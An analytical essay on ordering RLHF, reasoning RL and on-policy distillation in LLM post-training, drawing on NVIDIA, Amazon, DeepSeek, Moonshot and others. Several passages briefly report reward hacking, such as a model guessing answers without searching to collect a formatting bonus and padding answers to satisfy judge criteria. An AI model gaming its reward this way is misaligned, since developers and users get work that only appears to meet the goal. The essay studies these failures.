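Ordinary preference data is a poor guide to such questions. Suppose a user asks Super who made it, and one response fluently names the wrong company while the other is plain but correct. A reward model trained only on human preferences may not have learned which company is right. If its instructions include a principle stating Super's name and developer, it can score the wrong answer lower. Principles could also save work, because changing a sentence in the reward model's instructions is far easier than collecting thousands of new preferences. NVIDIA's main results don't isolate the effect of the principles.

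Super also got much more preference training than Nano's recipe specified. NVIDIA used its reward model alongside the verifiable rewards throughout the multi-environment stage, then ran the separate RLHF stage on 18 billion tokens. The Super edition of NVIDIA's *Stage 2* gives the batch size as 128 prompts with 16 responses each. If responses averaged 5,000 tokens, the RLHF stage would have taken about 1,760 steps, more than four times as many as DeepSeek was willing to run.

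Two settings may have made this safer. The RLHF stage is the only one of Super's RL stages with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, though the penalty is light, with β at 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value. NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)* page also lists a reward for making the correct tool call, in addition to the preference reward. This presumably helps preserve a skill that Super had just been trained on extensively.

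The finished Nemotron 3 Super scores 73.9 on Arena-Hard v2, just behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 75.2 and far behind OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 90.3. So an elaborate RLHF stage doesn't guarantee the best result on a benchmark scored by a judge model. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA uses a chat model trained with RLHF as one of several teachers in distillation, according to its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide.

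### A smaller judge for Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It went through eight stages in order: SFT, reasoning RL, coding RL, instruction-following RL, three stages of RL for tool-using agents, and RLHF. Amazon put RLHF last to limit how long the model trains on a reward that it could learn to exploit.

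Chang and colleagues give two reasons for the RLHF stage in Rufus-Air. The model's final answers had grown longer over SFT and RL without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content. RLHF was supposed to shorten these answers, whereas in NVIDIA's Nano the preference reward itself made the chain of thought longer.

Amazon used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, instead of training its own, because it wanted a recipe that others could reproduce. This is a conventional reward model that scores each response separately. It has 8 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of NVIDIA's. Chang and colleagues warn that its scores are noisy and that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response.

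They considered prompts from three public datasets. Before training, they removed examples with empty or otherwise defective responses and had the Skywork model score the rest:

| Dataset | Examples kept | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Average length, preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 of 84,402 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 1,055 tokens |
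| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 of 38,459 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 of 112,052 | −4.2 | −8.4 | 79 tokens |

In trial runs on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. HelpSteer3 looks like the best choice because the Skywork reward model separates its good and bad responses most clearly, but its requests were too varied and complex for the model to score reliably. Prompts about instruction following and tool use had the same problem, since the model's scores didn't reflect whether a response had met a complicated set of constraints.

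Amazon chose HH-RLHF, an older collection of short conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless. Training on all of its prompts noticeably hurt coding and instruction following, so the team used only the 75,815 that passed the filter. Rufus-Air generated responses to these prompts, and the Skywork model scored them. The team didn't use the dataset's own responses or preference labels.

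HelpSteer3 failed for Amazon but was one of NVIDIA's main sources. NVIDIA trained its reward model on HelpSteer3's human labels and then ran RLHF on the same prompts. The obvious difference is that NVIDIA's reward model was much larger than Amazon's, wrote out its reasoning and had already been trained on those examples. So whether a set of prompts suits RLHF probably depends on whether the reward model can judge the answers. A team with a small reward model may do better with simple prompts.

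### Length and noise in Amazon's reward

Amazon's length penalty lowers the score of an overlong response only if the score is positive, probably because scaling down a negative score would raise it. Cutting −5 by a fifth, for example, gives −4, which would reward the response for being too long. But this also means that responses with negative scores aren't penalized for length. That could matter on HH-RLHF, where even the preferred responses average −4.2, although Rufus-Air's own responses may well score higher.

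In an experiment from the preceding search stage, a language model graded answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and didn't always give the same answer the same grade. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify this noise.

Chang and colleagues therefore ran the search stage with and without the division. The run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation, with scores of 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it. This directly tests the weakness in R1's final stage, but on search questions instead of chat. A reward model's scores are noisy in much the same way, so dropping the division might help in RLHF too.

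### What RLHF changed in Rufus-Air

Amazon released the model from iteration 29 of the RLHF run. These are the scores from before and after the stage:

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
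| BrowseComp (web search) | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Seal-0 (web search) | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 51.1 | 51.1 |

Rufus-Air gained on both judge benchmarks and lost almost nothing elsewhere. The largest drop, on Seal-0, amounts to three of 111 questions and could easily be chance. These scores show no sign of the decline in reasoning that DeepSeek saw in its long trial run with a preference reward. But DeepSeek's decline was in coding, and Amazon's table of results by stage has no coding scores from immediately before RLHF. SWE-bench Verified did fall from 67.8 to 65.6 between the coding-agent stage and the finished model. The search stage also came in between, so either search training or RLHF could have caused the drop, if it is real.

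During training, Amazon tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard v2 prompts every five steps. It didn't train on those prompts, and the scores are a different measure from the final win rate. But if those scores influenced the choice of iteration 29, Arena-Hard v2 was not a fully independent test of the gains.

Amazon also ran three other models through the same evaluation. GLM-4.5-Air is Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model, and INTELLECT-3 is also built on that base.

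| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air before RLHF | 83.1 | 38.6 |
| Rufus-Air after RLHF | 89.1 | 53.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 74.5 | 61.5 |

Before it had any preference training, Rufus-Air already did much better on hard prompts than even Nemotron 3 Super, which had a great deal of such training. Seven stages of SFT and RL with other rewards had evidently taught Rufus-Air much of what the judge scores highly in answers to technical questions. In R1, by contrast, the judge scores rose most in the final stage.

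In creative writing, RLHF mostly repaired a weakness. Rufus-Air started the stage with the lowest score in the table, and RLHF closed about two thirds of the gap to GLM-4.5-Air. The training prompts came from short conversations, so a fair amount of what the model learned seems to have carried over to longer writing.

It is less clear what problem RLHF fixed, because Amazon reports Arena-Hard v2 scores only for the last two checkpoints. The RL stages may have eroded an ability the model had after SFT, or SFT may never have taught it to write well. GLM-4.5-Air's score shows that the base model can support better creative writing than Rufus-Air's, but it doesn't show which of Amazon's first seven stages fell short.

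## Should preference training come last, first or alongside reasoning?

Amazon put RLHF at the end of Rufus-Air's training, and NVIDIA put it late in Nemotron 3's. Another NVIDIA team ran it before any other RL, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, have run it together with reasoning RL. The developers disagree partly because they saw preference training have different effects. Amazon treats it as risky and best kept short, but the second NVIDIA team found that it made a model much better at programming.

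### Last, because the reward is easy to game

Chang and colleagues ordered Rufus-Air's stages mainly by how easily the model could game each reward. Reasoning RL and coding RL, which use verifiable rewards, come first, and RLHF, which relies on a reward model, comes last.

Rewards from a language model are not always easy to game. Instruction-following RL uses a language model to judge some responses, yet it comes before two agent stages that use only rules and tests. Chang and colleagues reason that the model already followed instructions fairly well, so it had little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious reward hacking.

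The model's answers depended heavily on the conditions Amazon gave the judge. Each prompt came with a list of conditions, such as leaving shellfish off a menu because the user had mentioned an allergy earlier in the conversation. A response earned the reward only if it met every condition, and the model's final answers became shorter during training. When Amazon added about ten desirable but optional conditions per prompt, the model began to write long, repetitive answers aimed at covering as many as possible.

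Simple rules can fail too. In the search stage, Amazon gave a bonus for putting an answer in the required box. The model learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching, so Amazon removed it.

The position of RLHF matters because of the training that follows it. If a model picks up a bad habit in its last stage, no later training builds on the habit or corrects it. Putting RLHF last doesn't in itself shorten the model's exposure to a risky reward. Rufus-Air had 29 iterations of RLHF, and it could have had the same 29 at the start.

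Chang and colleagues concede that their order doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage updates the same parameters. The gains from reasoning RL still mostly held. GPQA fell from 73.5 to 73.4 and AIME 2026 from 87.4 to 87.1 between the end of reasoning RL and the end of instruction-following RL. Amazon measured the second checkpoint twice and got 71.1 on GPQA the other time, so these readings are noisy.

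Amazon tested one part of the order by running instruction-following RL from both the SFT checkpoint and a checkpoint that had been through reasoning RL. The second gained more, and the difference was largest on AdvancedIF, which has the most complex instructions of Amazon's tests. That makes sense, because following instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs of under 40 words each and using a particular word once takes some planning. In the version Amazon kept, instruction-following RL raised AdvancedIF from 45.5 to 62.9 and lowered AIME 2025 by 1.2 points, about a third of a problem.

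This is a reason to do some reasoning RL before instruction training, but it's weak evidence about order. Amazon gives no scores for the comparison, and the checkpoint that gained more had also received an extra stage of training. A better test would run the same two stages in both orders and compare the finished models.

### ZAYA1-8B leaves chat to a light final stage

The San Francisco company Zyphra also leaves preferences until the end. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a small model that uses about 0.76 billion of its 8.4 billion parameters per token. Its RL has four stages:

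1. a warm-up on mathematics and puzzles
2. a curriculum of 400 kinds of task that adapts its difficulty to the model
3. mathematics and code, including practice at combining several attempts at a problem
4. "behavioral" RL for chat style, instruction following and preferences

Zyphra measured its headline mathematics and coding scores before the fourth stage. Its reported 91.9% on AIME 2025, which used a method that combines many attempts, therefore comes from a checkpoint without the final chat training.

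Washbourne and colleagues describe the last stage as lightweight polishing that targets behaviour, not mathematics or code. But a stage can affect skills it doesn't target. Programming performance fell in DeepSeek's long trial with a helpfulness reward, even though the trial wasn't aimed at programming. The headline scores can't show whether Zyphra avoided this, because they leave out the last stage.

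### First, to stop the model from rambling

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) start RL with RLHF, then train on one kind of task at a time: instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and finally software engineering. They call this sequence Cascade RL and apply it to models built on Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base.

RLHF is the first RL stage, but NVIDIA had already fine-tuned the models on long worked reasoning, much of it from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1. The models could reason before RLHF began, but they used more tokens than they needed. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, small and medium-sized models at this point failed to finish 15–20% of their AIME attempts, and an unfinished attempt gets no credit even if its reasoning is good.

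NVIDIA's RLHF discourages overlong chains of thought by how it scores unfinished responses. The reward model normally receives only the final answer, as in DeepSeek's and Amazon's recipes. If the model reaches the 12,000-token limit before its chain of thought ends, the reward model receives the whole unfinished text instead and usually gives it a low score, because its training data contained nothing similar. In Nemotron 3 Nano, by contrast, the preference reward made the chain of thought longer until NVIDIA added a length correction.

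Wang and colleagues publish scores after every stage. These are for the 8B model that always thinks before it answers:

| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instruction RL | Maths RL | Code RL | Software RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| IFBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
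| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

NVIDIA removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts, yet RLHF raised the model's LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points. That is almost three quarters of the model's total gain on the test, and more than three times the gain from the stage that trained it on programming problems.

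I doubt that the model learned much about programming from the reward model. After RLHF, a closely related 8B model used far fewer reasoning tokens and was more accurate on easy, medium and hard problems. The simplest explanation is that the model already knew how to solve many of these problems and now reached an answer more often. If so, RLHF helped by reducing rambling, and another way of limiting length might have done the same. NVIDIA's mathematics stage also begins with a tighter token limit to shorten the reasoning. Running the first stage with its token limit but no preference reward would show how much the preferences contributed.

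NVIDIA's RLHF stage lasted about 800 steps, twice as many as the preference part of R1's final stage. Several differences could explain why reasoning didn't suffer as it did in DeepSeek's trial:

- The model hadn't yet had any RL on mathematics or code, so it had less to lose.
- NVIDIA kept those subjects away from the reward model. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in cost 2% on AIME 2025.
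- The reward model has 72 billion parameters. When NVIDIA compared several sizes, the smaller ones paid more attention to a response's style and less to its overall quality.
- The RLHF prompts came from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse.

The last two points also help explain Amazon's caution. If a developer starts with RLHF, every later stage starts from a model trained on the reward model's scores, which is riskier with an 8-billion-parameter reward model than with one nine times the size.

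### How much of the early preference training survives?

If RLHF comes first, the four stages after it could undo its gains. The 8B model gained 18.2 points on Arena-Hard from RLHF and was still 14.1 points above its SFT score after the last stage, so it kept about 77% of the gain. The 14B model kept 78%, and a third model, which can answer with or without thinking, kept 89%.

Most of the loss came during instruction-following RL. A program that checks whether a response follows instructions doesn't assess its quality, so a badly written summary of under 300 words gets full marks for meeting the limit. Mathematics RL lowered the score by another two points in the 8B model, and the two coding stages hardly changed it.

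Wang and colleagues argue that models forget less in RL than in SFT. In SFT, old examples disappear unless the developer includes them again. In RL, the model trains on its own responses, so its old behaviour keeps appearing and persists if it still earns a reward. They add that most rewards are compatible, because shorter and less repetitive responses help nearly everywhere. NVIDIA also keeps the prompts in each stage distinct and moves from general skills to specialised ones, so that generic chat training can't overwrite specialised skills.

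The IFEval scores show the limits of this argument. RLHF cut the 8B model's score by 20.8 points and the 14B model's by 13.6. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to RLHF prompts that resemble IFEval's, together with a reward model that favors qualities at odds with strict constraints. If a user asks for at most 50 words, for example, the reward model may well give a higher score to a fuller answer of 80. Wang and colleagues accept that forgetting can occur where rewards conflict, and this looks like such a case.

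The next stage more than reversed the loss, raising the 8B model's IFEval score to 83.3. This is the best evidence against ending with RLHF, at least in NVIDIA's version, because the 8B model would then have been pleasant to talk to but bad at following exact instructions.

Amazon ended Rufus-Air's training with RLHF and didn't see the loss that NVIDIA did. The model scored 95.7 on IFEval after the coding-agent stage and 95.4 once training was complete. Amazon's RLHF stage was much shorter than NVIDIA's and used only simple conversations. RLHF therefore doesn't have to cause this loss, which depends on what the reward model has to judge and for how long.

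### RLHF moves to the middle in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Three months later, the same group changed the order. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) begin RL with instruction following, then train on several kinds of task together. They apply RLHF after this and a round of distillation, but before training on long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

This puts instruction following before RLHF, the reverse of the first version's order. The earlier team had also tried this order and reported much worse results. The two findings may not conflict, because the second model has a different base, far more training data and a distillation step meant to recover scores that fall during training. But if changing other parts of the process can make a bad order work well, neither order is right in general.

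Yang and colleagues still describe RL on one domain at a time as remarkably resistant to forgetting. That claim is now weaker than it sounded in the first paper, because they also say that harder and more varied RL environments can cause scores to fall. They added the distillation for this reason.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 starts from the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano, which makes the two recipes worth comparing:

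| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 72.1 | 88.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| IFBench | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| BFCL v4 (tool calling) | 53.8 | 52.9 |

The newer recipe is better at both chat and programming, so a developer doesn't have to give up one for the other. But this doesn't show that the middle is the best place for RLHF, because the recipes also use very different SFT data, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

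### Alongside, so that no skill goes unpractised

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, on reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences together in one RL stage. DeepSeek says it did this to balance performance across domains and avoid the forgetting that comes with training in several stages. If every batch contains some mathematics, a model that gets steadily worse at mathematics will lose reward for it.

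The rewards still differ by task. Reasoning and agent tasks use rule-based rewards for the outcome, with a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. For general requests, a generative reward model scores each response against criteria written for that prompt. This extends the approach used in the last 400 steps of R1's training to a whole RL stage.

NVIDIA's Nano team mixed tasks with verifiable rewards for a similar reason, having found that RL on a single kind of task damaged other skills. Wang and colleagues disagree and also point to the practical drawbacks of mixing. A program can compare a mathematics answer with the reference almost instantly, but checking one batch of code took NVIDIA 1,172 seconds, and still took 416 seconds after it reorganised the work. If the two share a batch, the mathematics results may have to wait for the code. Separate stages also let a developer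 choose a different length limit and temperature for each task. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compromises by training tasks together when their responses and checking times are similar.

Even the original Nemotron-Cascade isn't strictly sequential. To stop instruction-following RL from undoing RLHF in the models that always think, NVIDIA keeps the preference reward model running during that stage. A response that breaks an instruction gets 0. One that follows them all gets

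reward = 1 + sigmoid(z)

where z is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose four responses to a request for a 300-word summary get the following scores:

| Response | Reward model score | Under the word limit? | z | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | No | +1.34 | 0 |
| B | 6 | Yes | +0.45 | 1.61 |
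| C | 4 | Yes | −0.45 | 1.39 |
| D | 2 | Yes | −1.34 | 1.21 |

Instruction following always outweighs preference in the reward, so any response that follows the instructions scores higher than any that doesn't. Even the best-written response gets no reward if it is too long, but a careless summary can't get the full reward either. The Arena-Hard score still fell by about three points in this stage.

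NVIDIA also penalises mixed languages in RLHF, mathematics RL and code RL. In mathematics RL, a response that switches language gets −1, while an ordinary wrong answer gets 0. NVIDIA found that the same penalty hurt programming, probably because it can reinforce wrong answers for their consistent language when every attempt at a problem fails. DeepSeek's language reward has the same weakness. For code, NVIDIA instead gives mixed-language responses 0, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Developers can train alignment goals alongside reasoning, but they need to choose the size of each reward carefully.

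### Kimi K2 judges its own answers

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, also combines verifiable rewards and preferences in one RL stage, with K2 itself taking the place of a separate reward model. K2 answers without a long chain of thought, so its results are less direct evidence about reasoning models. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. During SFT, Moonshot includes preference data so that K2 learns to judge responses as well as write them.
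2. In RL, K2 writes several responses to an everyday request.
3. K2 then acts as a critic and compares the responses in pairs, using written rubrics.
4. The resulting ranking determines each response's reward.
5. K2 also practises tasks with verifiable rewards, and Moonshot uses its responses to those tasks to keep updating the critic.

Some rubrics apply to all requests and cover clarity, engaging conversation and objectivity. Others block known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Annotators write other rubrics for particular kinds of prompts.

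The fifth step addresses a problem with ordinary reward models. They usually stay fixed while the model being trained changes, so they end up scoring responses unlike any they learned from. K2's critic changes along with K2. If the critic ranks a program that fails its tests above one that passes, Moonshot can use the test results to correct it through further training.

No test can correct the critic's judgement of wedding toasts in the same way. Moonshot is relying on better judgement about code and mathematics to carry over to matters of taste. That seems more plausible for factual accuracy or sound argument than for humour. The critic may also miss the same flaws as the writer, since both are K2. Moonshot warns that its rubrics discourage hedging, so they may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

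To limit response length, Moonshot sets a token budget for each type of task, then cuts off and penalizes any response that exceeds it. To keep K2 from forgetting older skills, it adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting a set of carefully chosen examples, so each RL update in effect includes a little SFT.

Length control had already been part of Kimi k1.5, Moonshot's reasoning model from January 2025. Its adjustment compares each response with others to the same question:

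λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The rule adds λ to the reward of a correct response, so the shortest gains half a point and the longest loses half a point. A wrong response can lose reward but can't gain any, however short it is. NVIDIA's length control for Nano uses much the same idea, and Chang and colleagues use a related penalty in Rufus-Air's reasoning RL.

Moonshot revised both parts of the K2 recipe in Kimi K2.5, from early 2026. It extended generative reward models from chat to coding and search agents, and used several alternative rubrics to make any single one harder to exploit. It also found that a model trained under rigid token budgets made poor use of extra thinking when later allowed it, so K2.5's training alternates between periods with and without a budget. The budgets were meant as a safeguard, and tests that allowed only short responses could easily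 have missed the problem they caused.

### Has anyone compared the orders fairly?

A fair comparison would start from one checkpoint, give each version the same data and compute, and change only the order of the training stages. No developer discussed here appears to have published one. Amazon is the most open about this gap. Chang and colleagues say that their sequence worked but that they haven't shown it to be optimal, and that earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped it.

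NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team comes closest, because it tried several sequences. It reversed RLHF and instruction following, and it ran an early version with mathematics and code RL before RLHF. It also went straight from RLHF to mathematics RL, with very similar results to running instruction following in between. But it describes all three outcomes without scores or matched budgets.

NVIDIA's team moved RLHF ahead of mathematics RL mostly for efficiency. After RLHF, a model starts mathematics RL with better scores and needs far fewer steps. Each of those steps takes a lot of compute, because responses can run to 40,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 in RLHF. It therefore makes sense to fix the rambling during RLHF, whether or not this changes the model's final performance.

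The order may not change the final mathematics score much. Wang and colleagues ran their mathematics recipe on five different 8B checkpoints and reached about 90% on AIME 2024 each time. They present this as a sign that the recipe is robust, but it also suggests that the starting checkpoint made little difference to the final score. They don't specify how many of the five had been through RLHF, so the result isn't conclusive.

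For now, developers have better reason to choose an order based on their own model's faults than to copy a successful recipe. If the fine-tuned model rambles, an early stage that shortens its responses will reduce the compute needed for all later RL. If the only available reward model is small, a brief final stage on simple prompts is safer, with a check before release that the model follows exact instructions. Outsiders could test these rules because NVIDIA has released the models and training data for both versions of Nemotron-Cascade, and the first version's 8B model is small enough for many university groups to train.

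## Can distillation restore what a later stage has damaged?

Every stage updates the same parameters, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught, whatever order the developer chooses. For example, RLHF damaged instruction following in NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron-Cascade model. The developer usually still has the checkpoint from before the damage. Releasing that checkpoint would discard everything the model has learned since, but the developer can use it as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the newer model generates responses and the older one scores every token.

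### How a teacher grades each token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, gives a simple version of the method:

1. The student, which is the model in training, writes a response to a prompt.
2. The developer runs that response through the teacher. The teacher writes nothing of its own, but its output shows how probable it considers each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
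3. Each token gets its own advantage, which compares the two models' probabilities.
4. An RL update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

For the token y at position t, the advantage is

A_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t)

Suppose a user asks whether 17 is prime and wants a one-word answer. The student writes "Yes" and then, instead of stopping, "because". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the grades look like this:

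| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| because | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |

The distillation update barely changes the probability of "Yes" and makes "because" much less likely. GRPO with a reward for following the instruction would fail the whole response and give both tokens the same negative advantage, penalizing the correct "Yes" along with the mistake. According to Thinking Machines Lab, RL teaches a roughly fixed amount of information per response, regardless of length, while distillation teaches an amount that grows with the number of tokens.

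Averaged over what the student might write, these updates reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. At each position this is

D(student‖teacher) = Σ p_student(v) · log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the student's only alternative to "because" was to stop, with probability 0.50 against the teacher's 0.95, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.50/0.05) + 0.5 × log(0.50/0.95), or about 0.83. It reaches zero when the two models agree.

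The divergence is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability, not the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes. SFT on a teacher's responses can't provide these corrections, because those responses contain only situations the teacher gets into. The drawback is that the student learns very little about good responses it never writes.

The grades can also show where a response goes wrong. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The model did the arithmetic but didn't account for the ice melting. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave the worst grades to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the reasoning before it.

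### Restoring instruction following

Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The model had already been through Qwen's post-training. It learned the material but got worse at following instructions. Mixing in chat examples written by Qwen3-8B reduced this decline, but no proportion of chat data prevented it entirely. Updating only a small set of added parameters, a common way to limit forgetting, didn't prevent it either, and the model learned less about the documents.

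The lab then took the version trained on 70% documents and 30% chat and distilled the original Qwen3-8B into it, using general chat prompts that had nothing to do with the company:

| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

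Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval, and knowledge of the documents also rose. This is direct evidence of repair, because the lab reports the IFEval score before the damage, after it and after distillation. But the damage was mild. The lab reports no distillation of the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can undo severe forgetting. The damage also came from SFT on documents, and preference training or reasoning RL might cause a different kind of damage.

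Thinking Machines Lab also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unmodified responses, and the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The lab's explanation is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model a little, and the fixed examples then no longer quite match what it would write. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new responses and the teacher stays fixed, so these errors don't build up in the same way. During Qwen3's thinking-mode fusion, Qwen tried to protect the model's reasoning by fine-tuning it on its own solutions. The same mismatch may be one reason why Qwen3-32B lost some of its mathematical ability at that stage, although Qwen didn't test this.

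### What does it cost?

Qwen compared distillation with RL on its 8B model, starting both from a checkpoint that had been fine-tuned on a teacher's responses. Thinking Machines Lab reprints the figures:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Checkpoint plus RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Checkpoint plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

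Distillation gave the better model with a tenth of the computing. The tests cover mathematics and science, so they don't measure alignment. The comparison also overstates distillation's advantage as a way to build a new skill, because it leaves out the computing needed to train the larger teacher. This omission matters less for repair, since the developer already has the old checkpoint to use as the teacher.

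Distillation can save compute even when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8B base model on mathematics by RL, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. It argues that most of the work in RL is searching for a good strategy, and that a student can skip the search by learning a strategy that has already been found.

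### Old checkpoints as teachers

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the most direct example of using distillation for repair. *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by reasoning RL, RL for agent tasks and then general RL, which covers correctness, empathy and writing quality. Z.ai warns that training for one objective after another can weaken earlier skills, so it adds a final stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation.

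The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages, including reasoning RL and general RL. Each teacher scores responses to prompts from its own RL training set, so a competition problem would go to the reasoning checkpoint and a role-play request to the general one. GLM-5 generates only one response per prompt in this stage, because the advantage comes from the comparison with the teacher.

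The reasoning checkpoint comes from before general RL, so distilling from it may bring back habits that general RL had corrected. On mathematics problems, the student learns to write more like that checkpoint. If the checkpoint tended to write disorderly chains of thought, for example, the student could pick them up again along with the mathematics. Z.ai says that the stage quickly recovers lost skills, but its description includes no scores from before and after, so outsiders can't check the recovery or this side effect.

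Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses distillation midway through RL, before RLHF and the later specialised stages, so it can't repair damage from those stages. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) classes the public account of this step as less detailed than those for Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

### Specialists that never share a training run

Other developers try to avoid the damage instead of repairing it. They train a separate specialist for each skill, then distil all of them into one student. If the preference stage ruins the chat specialist's programming, the harm matters much less, because the student can learn programming from another specialist.

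DeepSeek has gone furthest, entirely replacing the mixed RL stage of DeepSeek-V3.2 with distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trains more than ten specialists, each with its own SFT and GRPO, then trains a student to minimise a weighted sum of its divergences from them. Some specialists also differ in how long they think, so the same process gives the student its quick and slow modes. DeepSeek says this practically avoids the losses that often come from mixed RL or from averaging parameters, the method SK Telecom used for A.X K1, but its account of the stage includes no comparison to support that claim.

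For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept a mixed RL stage and added distillation after it, because each batch mixed so many kinds of task that each kind got too few examples to learn from. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers, including one for chat that had been through several rounds of RLHF, one for instruction following and factual accuracy, and others for software, search and science. It distilled them into the student, trained some new teachers from the improved student, and distilled again.

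DeepSeek and NVIDIA disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. In the example above, the student gets −2.30 if it writes "because" and +0.64 if it stops. Those average to −0.83, the exact divergence with its sign reversed, but any single response gives a noisy estimate. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it calculates the divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing that many numbers for every position would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities when it needs them.

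In preliminary experiments, NVIDIA tried matching the teacher's probabilities more fully and got consistently worse results on some agent tasks. It guesses that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable when the student's text is unlike what the teacher would write, and that using more of them adds noise. Neither company publishes scores for the comparison, and their teachers and tasks differ, so both could be right about their own models.

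### How close does the student get?

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is the other large model with several teachers. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), most of them are specialists trained by RL in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. Where Xiaomi had no better model, a copy of the student served as its own teacher. Both Xiaomi and NVIDIA give scores for the student and for the best or most relevant teacher:

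| Model | Benchmark | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
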